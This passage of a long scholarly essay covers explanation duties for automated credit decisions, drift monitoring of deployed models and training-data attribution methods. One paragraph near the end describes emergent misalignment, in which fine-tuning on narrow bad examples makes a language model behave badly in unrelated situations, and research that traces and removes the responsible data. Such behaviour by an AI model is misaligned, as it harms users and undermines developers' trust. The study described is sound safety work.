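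A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the applicant may learn that income was a reason but not that an income of 54,000 dollars would have been enough. The lender must still describe factors it actually scored, so it can't invent a reason. It probably also can't give reasons averaged over retrained models if those reasons include a factor that the model in use ignores.

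### Do these duties promise too much?

Babic and Cohen think that laws requiring explanations of opaque models promise something the usual methods can't provide. They describe software such as LIME and SHAP as approximating a model after the fact. In their view, the resulting explanations aren't unique and don't give the actual reasons for a decision, so people can't use them to decide what to do next.

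They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that admits students by college grade average and score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On invented data for 150 applicants, a small neural network makes six mistakes and a linear formula makes nine. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that closely matches the network near an LSAT score of 165. An applicant with a score of 175 who relied on this line would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. To explain another applicant's rejection, the school needs a second line, which conflicts with the first.

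LIME isn't supposed to be accurate that far from the case it explains, and Babic and Cohen acknowledge that each applicant would get a separate line. They take this as further evidence of insincerity, but different applicants can have different true reasons under a single rule. For example, a bank might refuse anyone whose debts exceed a limit and score the rest. The explanations are insincere only if the bank presents them as a general rule that it doesn't follow. The example works better as a warning that applicants who plan to reapply will have to use the explanation for a case that differs from the original.

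The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield defends a weaker duty. She argues that people need a justification more than a causal account, so a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, whether or not it produced the decision. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows because of cloud but blames the distance between the planes, the follower won't slow at the next cloud, and they may collide. Babic and Cohen accept that judges can't always know their own motives, but a bank can choose a model whose reasons are available. Their reply seems right for anyone who has to plan. The postcode example also shows how Hadfield's standard could protect discrimination, because a high debt ratio is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

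Babic and Cohen propose making readable models the default and allowing an opaque one when there is evidence that it is more suitable. Where procedural justice matters most, such as in criminal justice or the allocation of donated organs, they would sometimes accept a less accurate model in order to see how it reaches its decisions.

Their criticism is a good reason not to accept a LIME approximation as proof of why a bank refused someone, but a weaker reason to drop the duty to explain, since much of what the duty achieves doesn't depend on such approximations. Suppose an applicant's debt ratio is 13, but a clerk misheard it and recorded 30. With the correct figure, the score is 40 − 13 + 6 = 33, and the bank approves the loan. The applicant only needs to see the data to find this error, and the bank can confirm its effect by running the model again. The same check would work equally well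 with a neural network.

Contesting a decision takes more than correcting the data. The CJEU reasoned that people can't fully use their right to challenge an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. CK's case supports this, even though the agency's explanation was bad. She could compare the explanation with the refusal, which gave her something definite to challenge, and the agency now has to account for the difference.

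Explaining a decision also shows respect for the applicant, whether or not the applicant gets it changed. A bank that gives its reasons treats the applicant as someone who can answer them, for instance by arguing that a year spent caring for a parent shouldn't count as a gap in employment. But this argument supports only a duty to give the real reasons. An applicant who spends months answering an invented reason is worse off than if the bank had admitted that it couldn't explain the decision.

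## What monitoring the incoming data can add

A bank that promises to give real reasons has to know what data its model received. The explanations so far have each covered one decision, or one model, at one moment. But a deployed model gets new inputs every day, and a bank can record them and track how they change without access to the model's internals. It's less obvious what this adds to an explanation.

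### What a bank can record

The simplest record is a log of each input and where it came from. A faithful attribution can't show that a clerk misheard an applicant's debt ratio, because it describes what the model did with the number entered. Finding that mistake requires a record of what the applicant said. Software can catch more obvious errors, such as an empty field or a debt ratio that doesn't match the income and payments on the same form.

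A log of incoming data is useful only for as long as it is kept. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform on chest X-rays at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in Britain. The platform kept its raw data for 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data after this period had ended, so they could report on inputs and outputs only for the other trust.

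Besides the individual inputs, a bank can track several things over time:

| What the bank tracks | What a change may indicate | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of inputs | Different applicants, or a fault in data collection | After enough new cases |
| Distribution of outputs | Higher or lower scores than before | After enough new cases |
| Distribution of attributions | Features that push scores further, or less far, than before | After enough new cases |
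| Correct labels | The model has become less accurate | Often much later |

The correct label for a loan is whether the borrower repaid, which the lender learns only later. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives the delay as 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. Refused applicants never get a label, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, therefore separates monitoring before anyone acts on the predictions, when there are no labels, from monitoring afterwards, when labels are often available. Nearly all the difficulties below concern the period without labels.

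### Measuring a change

Input drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$. Banks often measure it with the population stability index, or PSI. They divide a feature into bands and compare the share of cases in each band during a reference period, $p_i$, with the share now, $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose half of past applicants earned less than 50,000 dollars. If 70% of this month's applicants earn less than that, the population stability index (PSI) for these two income bands is 0.17. If 72% do, it is 0.21, just above a common alarm threshold of 0.2.

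The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which doesn't need bands, compares the shares of old and new cases below each possible value and reports the largest gap. Neither method, applied to one feature at a time, reveals a change in how features vary together. Analysts can look for such a change with the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more cases from the same period resemble each other than they resemble cases from the other period. They can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier has found no difference.

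Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a change matters. With a million applications in each period, a KS gap of about 0.002 is significant at the 5% level. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

### Why inputs alone can't reveal concept drift

Concept drift is a change in how the correct answer depends on the input, $P(Y\mid X)$. Suppose a recession makes borrowers more likely to default, but the mix of loan applications stays the same. Of every 1,000 loans the bank approves, 150 now end in default instead of 50. No statistic computed from the application forms can detect this change.

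To see why, let $t(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ be any statistic calculated from $n$ independent inputs, and let $A$ be the set of values that trigger an alarm. The chance of an alarm is

$$\Pr(\text{alarm})=\int \mathbf{1}\{t(x_1,\dots,x_n)\in A\}\,dP(x_1)\cdots dP(x_n)$$

The correct answers, $Y$, don't appear in this formula. If $P(X)$ stays the same, the chance of an alarm stays the same, however much $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore has a 5% chance of going off in the recession, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

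The argument also applies to the model's outputs, confidence and attributions, since a fixed model calculates all of them from the inputs. Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models could expose concept drift, but if all the models are fixed, their disagreement also depends only on the inputs. Comparing models can help only if at least one of them has learned from recent labels, and then the information comes from those labels.

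The blind spot has limits. A missed first payment is a partial label that the bank sees within weeks. A real recession would also tend to lower incomes and change who applies, and a monitor could detect these changes. However, the monitor would react the same way if the new applicants repaid as reliably as the old ones.

Solozobov demonstrates the blind spot on 1,370,742 loans made through Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. He trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans and compared each later year with 2008, using four measures computed from the features and the model's predictions. In one version of the data, Solozobov flipped between 3% and 25% of the repayment labels each year and left the features unchanged. All four measures were identical to those for the original data in every year.

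This zero follows from the design, because the monitoring software never reads the labels. Changing them couldn't affect its results, and ten invented loans would have given the same zero. Solozobov accepts this and presents the zero as a check that no labels had leaked into the software. The result isn't evidence of how often concept drift happens in lending or how much damage it does.

The unaltered loans are more informative. The PSI for the features was already 0.51 in 2009, twice the study's alarm threshold of 0.25, and from 2012 all four measures signalled drift every year. A monitor that is always sounding an alarm can't warn of anything new. When Solozobov added random noise to three of the features, the feature PSI for 2013 went from 1.89 to 1.94. Someone with both versions of the data can see the difference, but a bank would have only the noisy one. None of the study's measures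 is the accuracy of the model's predictions, so it also doesn't show which of the alarms a bank should have acted on. (A bank would normally retrain its model more than once in ten years, and Solozobov describes the setup as a stress test.)

### Drift in hospitals

Drift can also occur without any visible loss of accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. The researchers used a network to check each image for 14 findings, tracked the network's average AUC, and ran a drift test on the images and the network's outputs together. The drift test detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the AUC hardly changed.

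The stable AUC in the COVID-19 period doesn't settle whether the drift put patients at risk. An average over 14 findings can hide a problem with one of them. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. The average also doesn't cover diseases that aren't on the list, and Kore and colleagues warn that a classifier may label a new disease as normal.

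The amount of drift needed to trigger an alarm depends heavily on the number of images. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected an increase in the proportion of men once the increase reached 40%. With 500, none of the increases tried reached significance. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The kind of patient also matters. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%. Increases in inpatients, the most common type of patient, were easier to detect than increases in the much rarer outpatients. Kore and colleagues had first suspected that rare groups would be easier to detect, and they don't have an explanation for the result.

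The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, particularly at a small clinic. Frequent testing, however, produces false alarms. A hospital that ran an independent test at the 5% level every week would have about a 93% chance of at least one in a year without drift.

The British study also tracked how staff responded to the model. Luis and colleagues asked radiographers and trainee radiologists to accept or reject the findings of two commercial products in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one trust and rose at the other, and the researchers interpret the rise as a sign of growing over-reliance on the software. The products didn't change during the study, so the rise probably came from a change in the readers' behaviour. But the readers may have been learning which findings to trust, and distinguishing that from over-reliance would require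 knowing the correct diagnoses. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

### Looking for harmful changes without labels

Since most drift does no harm, researchers have tried to build alarms that go off only when accuracy falls. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, note that estimating accuracy without labels is impossible if the data can change in any way. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels must therefore assume that something about the data stays the same.

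Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict how wrong the original one will be. Their method works as follows:

1. Use old, labelled cases to train the second model.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a cutoff for its predictions so that most of the cases above the cutoff really do have large errors.
3. In use, keep track of the share of new cases above the cutoff.
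4. Raise an alarm when this share is clearly higher than the share of large errors in the old data plus a chosen margin.

The comparison in the last step uses confidence bounds that hold at every point in time, so a bank can check after each new case without false alarms accumulating.

The second model doesn't have to predict errors accurately, because it only has to rank most of the bad cases above most of the good ones. Researchers tested it on four public datasets, removing some groups from the training data and then gradually putting them back. The model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the cutoff still caught between 40% and 90% of the large ones. Usually no more than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms, although in some tests the figure reached 40%.

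The guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged cases don't become more common in use than they were in the old data. Suppose the second model flags self-employed applicants because the bank's model has done badly on them. If the bank starts asking them for audited accounts, its model may become accurate for them, but the second model will keep flagging them. If more of them then apply, there will be a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they report only small violations in realistic settings.

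The assumption also doesn't prevent missed alarms. If salaried applicants start to default more often but their applications look the same as before, the share of flagged cases doesn't change. The second model learned where the bank's model used to be wrong, and it can't detect that this has changed.

The method D3M, described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), uses the Rashomon effect. Suppose two features were always equal in the past. A model that outputs $x_1$ and another that outputs $x_2$ first disagree when a case arrives with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, which shows that the past data no longer determine the answer. D3M generates many variants of a network's last layer, finds the one that disagrees most often with the original network, and raises an alarm if its disagreement rate is unusually high compared with past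 data.

D3M assumes that the correct answer depends on the input in the same way as before, so it excludes concept drift. Under this assumption, and if the true rule is among the models considered, a fall in accuracy implies that some good model disagrees with the deployed one more than it used to. The converse is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues state a lemma under which more disagreement implies lower accuracy, provided the disagreement rate rises by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the most that the inputs have shifted and $\epsilon$ is the model's original error rate. But a shift of at most $\kappa$ can't change the frequency of anything, including disagreement between two fixed models, by more than $\kappa$. The lemma's condition can therefore be met only when $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ are both zero, which means that the inputs haven't shifted and the model originally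 made no errors. An alarm from D3M is best taken to mean that the model may now be wrong.

In experiments where accuracy was known to have fallen, D3M detected the problem 99% of the time from 50 images of lymph node tissue. With data from 50 heart patients, it detected the problem 69% of the time on average, but this rate varied widely between repeated runs (the standard deviation was 33 percentage points). D3M raised few alarms on hospital records where accuracy had barely changed over the years.

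### Monitoring the attributions

A feature that the model doesn't use can drift without affecting any decision. If the bank's form collects postcodes but the model ignores them, a change in postcodes will still set off a test on the inputs. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) monitor Shapley values instead of the inputs. They calculate these values for held-out old cases and for the new cases, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier has found no change in how the features contribute to the model's outputs. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions have changed.

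If the reference stays fixed, two inputs with different outputs must differ in at least one Shapley value. This follows from additive completeness, because inputs with identical Shapley values have the same total and therefore the same output.

If every applicant's income rises by 5,000 dollars and the bank updates its reference to the new average, all scores go up by 5 points, but each applicant's attributions stay the same. A bank that updates its reference every month could therefore miss a steady rise in its scores for years.

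The reverse doesn't hold, because attributions can change while the outputs don't. Mougan and colleagues use the model $f = x_1 + x_2$. In the old data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The outputs have the same distribution in both cases, lying between 1 and 3 and clustering around 2 (the paper mistakenly gives an even spread from 0 to 3, but this doesn't affect the argument). But with the old data as the reference, the attribution of $x_1$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in the old data and between 0.5 and 1.5 in the new data. Monitoring attributions would therefore detect a complete change that monitoring only outputs would miss. If the correct answer is still $x_1 + x_2$, the model is as accurate as before, so the alarm would be a false warning of failure even though the attributions did change.

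In another of their experiments, two features kept their individual distributions, but the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. KS tests on each feature found nothing, while the same tests on the Shapley values clearly detected the change. Simply calculating the correlation would also have detected it, since with 50,000 cases in each set the difference would have been more than 30 standard errors.

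The method is more useful for finding where a model's behaviour has changed. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. The attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where the change was largest for citizenship status. An analyst can start there, although the result doesn't show whether the predictions for Puerto Rico were worse.

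Monitoring attributions also has the flaws of the attributions themselves, including those caused by the rule for absent features. Mougan and colleagues mostly use versions of Shapley values that account for dependence between features. In the earlier example of the model $f = x_1$ with two features that were always equal, conditioning gave the unused $x_2$ a score of 0.25 for the input (1,1). If a fault changes $x_2$ to 0, its score becomes −0.25 and the score of $x_1$ rises from 0.25 to 0.75, even though the output is still 1. The monitor would then raise an alarm about an unused feature, which it was meant to avoid.

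Independent replacement avoids that problem, but the monitor can still point to the wrong feature. In the earlier model $4x_1x_2 - x_1$, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of zero for every case in the data. A quarter of the cases are (1,0), a quarter are (−1,0) and half are (0,1). If more (1,0) cases replace all the (−1,0) cases, the distribution of $x_1$ changes but that of $x_2$ does not. The attributions of $x_1$ are still all zero, while $x_2$ now has an attribution of −1 in half the cases instead of a quarter. An engineer who followed the alarm would therefore investigate $x_2$.

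Amazon and Google offer attribution monitoring to their cloud customers. Decker and colleagues object that nobody has established when a change in attributions reliably signals a loss of accuracy, and that attributions can themselves become unreliable on shifted data. They ask a narrower question, which is how much each shifted feature contributed to an estimated change in performance. Their method pairs each new input with the old input it most plausibly corresponds to, such as a photograph taken before there was dirt on the lens, and then uses Shapley values to divide the change among the features. Choosing the reference to fit the question is an improvement, but the performance estimate still requires an assumption about the missing labels, and the pairing is a guess about what the input would have looked like without the shift.

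Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't find concept drift either. Attributions are functions of the inputs, so the derivation above applies to them unchanged.

### Current practice and legal duties

It's hard to tell how well any of this works in real use. In November 2026, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on the subject, including 39 websites for monitoring tools, in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live use. The problem the sources mention most often is finding the cause of an alarm.

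Only two of the 94 sources reviewed by Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring for concept drift. This count somewhat understates the coverage, because comparing predictions with correct labels also reveals the effects of concept drift, and the review counts that separately. However, 15 sources list missing labels as an obstacle. Most of the available remedies use substitutes for the labels, and Naveed and colleagues consider the reliability of these substitutes an open problem.

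The law requires some monitoring but doesn't specify the method. Solozobov cites SR 11-7, 2011 guidance in which US bank regulators told banks to monitor their models continuously and compare the outputs with actual outcomes. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. For credit models, the Act's duties will have little practical effect before the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027.

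According to Solozobov, neither text specifies how to monitor a model while the labels are missing. A lender could run input tests every day and still miss a recession. If it deleted its logs after six months, it would no longer have the inputs by the time it learned who had repaid.

### What this adds to an explanation

Monitoring can show when an explanation has gone out of date, when it covers a case unlike any before, and sometimes when it is wrong. It can't by itself show how a model uses an input. A test on the distribution of incomes doesn't involve the model, and would give the same result if the bank made its decisions at random. Adding the model's outputs helps only partly. If two features are always equal, a model that outputs $x_1$ and a model that outputs $x_2$ produce identical logs, however long the bank keeps them. Adding attributions provides information about how the model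 treats each feature, but that information is only as good as the attribution method.

An explanation goes out of date when its reference no longer matches current applicants. The refused applicant's income of 40 scored −10 because past applicants averaged 50. If today's applicants average 60, the score against them is −20, and income accounts for 20 of the 29 missing points rather than 10 of 19. Both calculations are correct, but a bank that wants to compare the applicant with current applicants has to notice that the average has changed. The counterfactual explanation isn't affected, because an income of 54 would still secure the loan.

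Monitoring can also show that an input lies outside the range of past data. Suppose someone applies with an income of 120, a debt ratio of 90 and 5 years of employment. The formula gives 120 − 90 + 10 = 40, and the bank approves the loan. The attribution is faithful to the formula. Compared with the average past applicant, income adds 70 points and the debt ratio subtracts 65. But no past borrower had a debt ratio above 60, so the bank has no evidence that a point of debt ratio matters as much at 90 as at 30. The attribution doesn't show this, but a check against the records of past borrowers would, and the bank should include the result in the explanation.

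Such checks need some care because what counts as unusual depends on the threshold. Luis and colleagues chose a threshold that would mark up to about a tenth of the X-rays as outliers more or less automatically, so we can learn little from the number of outliers. The reasons X-rays were marked were more useful, since most of the outliers had image-quality problems that staff could fix.

Monitoring the incoming data is most informative when the data change in a way that tests a hypothesis about the model. Suppose an engineer suspects that a network for knee X-rays relies on a hospital's mark, and the hospital stops using the mark. Until then, the network had diagnosed disease in 30% of the hospital's patients. If the figure drops to 18% although the patients and the equipment are the same, the engineer has good evidence that the suspicion was right. If it stays at 30%, the mark probably contributed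 little. Likewise, if two features have always been equal and a fault sets one of them to zero, the engineer can then tell from the log which one the bank's model has been using.

Changes rarely happen one at a time. The hospital may have stopped using the mark because it bought a new scanner, and the scanner might account for the lower figure. An engineer can check whether the mark was responsible by adding it to the new X-rays and running the network again. That experiment is better evidence than the log and was possible all along, but someone had to suspect the mark before trying it. A sudden drop on 1 March gives an engineer who had never thought about the mark a reason to ask what changed that day.

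## Tracing a decision to training examples

A log of incoming data shows what a bank's model received, but not why the model responds to it as it does. Unlike feature scores, training-data attribution is used to identify which training examples led the model to respond that way.

### Leaving one example out

The standard definition of a training example's influence on a decision is its leave-one-out effect. This is the difference between the model's output for the case in question when trained on all the data and its output when retrained without that example.

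Suppose another bank predicts the loss on a new loan by averaging the losses on ten past loans to similar people, and refuses the loan if the prediction is 100 dollars or more. Nine of the past loans lost nothing and one lost 1,000 dollars. The prediction is 100 dollars, so the bank refuses. Without the loan that lost money, the prediction would be 0, and the bank would approve.

Doing this for every example in a dataset of a million would take a million retrainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a shortcut from statistics that needs only the trained model:

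$$m(\hat\theta_{-z})-m(\hat\theta)\ \approx\ \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on all $n$ examples, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without example $z$, and $m$ for the output being explained. $L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the model's error on $z$, and its gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, $z$ pulls on the parameters. The Hessian $H$ is the curvature of the average error. In directions where the curvature is low, moving the parameters barely raises the average error, so removing $z$ moves them further. $\nabla m$ converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output.

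The averaging model's only parameter, $\theta$, is the average. If the error for a loan that lost $y$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, the gradient for the bad loan is 100 − 1,000 = −900, and $H$ and $\nabla m$ are both 1. The formula predicts a change of −900/10 = −90, and the true change is −100. With 1,000 loans, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, the predictions closely matched the results of retraining. Looking for the most similar training images would not have worked as well. In one example, a training image of a 7 made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7.

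### Why the formula fails for deep networks

The derivation assumes that the error surface is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its lowest point. A neural network's error surface isn't bowl-shaped, and developers usually stop training before the network reaches a minimum. The assumptions can fail even for a model with two parameters. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, only the sum of their weights affects the error, so the surface is flat in one direction and $H$ has no inverse.

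Researchers usually replace $H$ with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant, called damping, so that an inverse exists. But *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that this changes what the formula estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that the result approximates the effect of adjusting the trained model to do better or worse on $z$ while penalising changes to its parameters and its other predictions. That can be informative, but it isn't the effect of training without $z$.

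*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian. It gives every training example a weight of 1, so removing an example means setting its weight to 0. It then works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how a tiny change in each weight would have changed the final output. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each member. The calculated rates of change are exact, but using them to predict the effect of a full removal is still an approximation.

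### Predicted and actual retraining

To test such a method, researchers remove a random 1% of the training data, retrain, and repeat hundreds of times with different subsets. They calculate the rank correlation between the method's predicted outputs and the actual ones. Ilyas and Engstrom report 0.96 for a small image network, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, they report 0.97, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma-2B test covers only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

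Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, repeated the comparison with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million parameters:

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Training divided into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model, with approximate curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

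Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further prediction takes the same amount again. For the image network, each prediction takes 15 minutes, so 500 would take more than five days on one processor. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to explain 500 predictions with only 50 backward passes through training by tracing combinations of predictions together. The correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.34 for an image network and from 0.995 to 0.39 for a language model.

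Some of the error in cheaper methods has a mundane cause. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that several methods assume a simple rule for updating the parameters, whereas most developers use a more complicated one called AdamW. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation for GPT-2 from between 0.37 and 0.48 to between 0.73 and 0.84, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B it rose from between 0.16 and 0.33 to between 0.28 and 0.67. (Their test removes an example from a single training step, so these figures aren't comparable with the ones in the table.)

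A method that scores well on random removals may still fail on the removals people care about. Someone who asks which examples caused a decision wants to remove the most influential ones, which may be a much bigger change than removing a random 1%. Quirke and colleagues tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and used MAGIC to find the 10% that contributed most to its knowledge of biosecurity. Retraining without those tokens raised the model's error on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

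### Two copies of one record

Suppose a clerk at the averaging bank entered the bad loan twice, so that two of the ten records show a loss of 1,000 dollars. The predicted loss is now 200 and the bank refuses. Without one copy, the average of the other nine is 111, and the bank still refuses. Removing any one of the other eight records doesn't change the decision either. By the leave-one-out test, no record had any effect on the decision. But the two copies together are the whole reason for it, because without both the average is 0 and the bank approves. The same thing happens with two features that are each enough for a decision.

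Scoring the predicted loss rather than the decision helps only partly. The influence formula gives −80 for each copy, or −160 in total, but removing both copies changes the prediction by −200.

Larger models show the same weakness. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) ranked training examples by their true leave-one-out effects. On average, removing the top two examples changed the error less than removing only the top one.

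Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of near-copies. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some answers appeared in five versions that differed by a token or so. Including a unique record reduced the model's error on that record by 1.41 on average, but including one with near-copies reduced it by only 0.50. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies far more closely, scoring 0.36 instead of 0.07 on a measure of overlapping wording. Using single-record scores to find memorised text would therefore have favoured the unique records, which the models reproduced less closely.

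Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples, which is large when both push the output in the same way. This improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six tests on groups of similar examples, by up to 0.67. They also used influence to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest single scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 for the pairwise version. Redundancy is therefore a serious problem in practice, and the correction only partly solves it. The extra term depends on the curvature of the output, and in the averaging model the output is a straight-line function of the parameter, so the estimate for the two copies would stay at −160.

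### What large language models learned from

Most of the retraining tests above concern fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for pretraining, the first and much larger stage, in which language models acquire most of their knowledge. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For items that only the model trained on the full data had learned, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

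The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

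These figures don't show that the other high-scoring sentences were mistakes. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, for instance Paris but not France. Such sentences may have helped. Removing the sentences that supported facts lowered the other main model's accuracy on those facts only from 18.8% to 15.1%, so it must have got many answers right without them. For grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested indirect sources by retraining. As Sindlinger and colleagues describe it, removing the most influential sentences without the pattern did more damage than removing the same number at random. That check took about 5,700 GPU hours, even though the models were tiny by current standards.

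### Matching text is a different question

A much faster tool looks for training documents that contain the same words as the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish all the training data. The system sorts every position in the 4.6 trillion tokens alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a computer can look up a phrase much as a person would look up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

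When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could open a matching training document and find its source web page, which helps in checking the claim. But Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the output. If thousands of other pages mention the fair in different words, the model would probably have written the same sentence without the matching page.

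A training document can also cause an output without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks it into short, common fragments, and OLMoTrace then no longer ranks the true source first. A match shows that the text was available to learn from, but retraining the model, or using a method that predicts the results of retraining well, is necessary to show that the text affected the output.

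### Finding errors and sources

Tracing is most useful to people who can change the training data. A mislabelled example usually has a large error and therefore a strong effect on the parameters, so a list of the most influential examples is a good place to look for mistakes. If the 1,000-dollar loss in the first version of the averaging model was a typo for 10, correcting it lowers the prediction from 100 to 1, and the applicant gets the loan. An explanation based only on the applicant's own data could not have revealed that error.

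Developers can also look for the source of an unwanted behaviour. Quirke and colleagues describe work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers had the model write several answers, used another language model to score each answer for bad behaviour, and traced those scores to the training data. Removing the data they found reduced the behaviour about as much as a leading filter for harmful text did, and sometimes more. *Concept Influence* (2026) traces a concept in the model's internal activity instead of a particular answer, and reports better filtering with the same amount of computing.

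Planted signals are harder to trace because they usually occur in many examples. Suppose 3,000 X-rays in the training data carry a hospital's mark. Removing one leaves 2,999, so each may get a score near zero, as with the duplicate loan. Even if marked X-rays top the list, someone has to notice the mark. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, most people who saw influential training images without a warning didn't reject the faulty model. Once an engineer suspects the mark, erasing it from all 3,000 images and retraining the model is a much better test than any list of scores.

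### Chance and missing data

Random differences between training runs affect influence scores as well as feature rankings. *f-INE* (2025) shows that just reshuffling the data can change an example's influence score from high to low. Suppose a credit score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one record shifts it by 0.1 points. Measuring that shift with a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 800 models trained with the record and 800 without it.

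Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variation by fixing the random choices, so that only the data can change the result. This suits an applicant who asks about the specific model used to reject them, but part of the effect may come from the chance order of that model's training examples. A researcher who wants to know how the data generally affect a model needs many runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore compare the whole range of outputs with and without an example. In one of their tests, removing a single point barely changed the average prediction but made it vary much more from run to run.

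None of these methods works without the training data, and the most accurate ones also need the intermediate stages of training. The developers of Llama and Qwen release only the finished models, so outsiders can use those methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves, as Quirke and colleagues note. Some developers don't even disclose what kinds of data they used. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of three trillion tokens, notes this about one model it uses for comparison.

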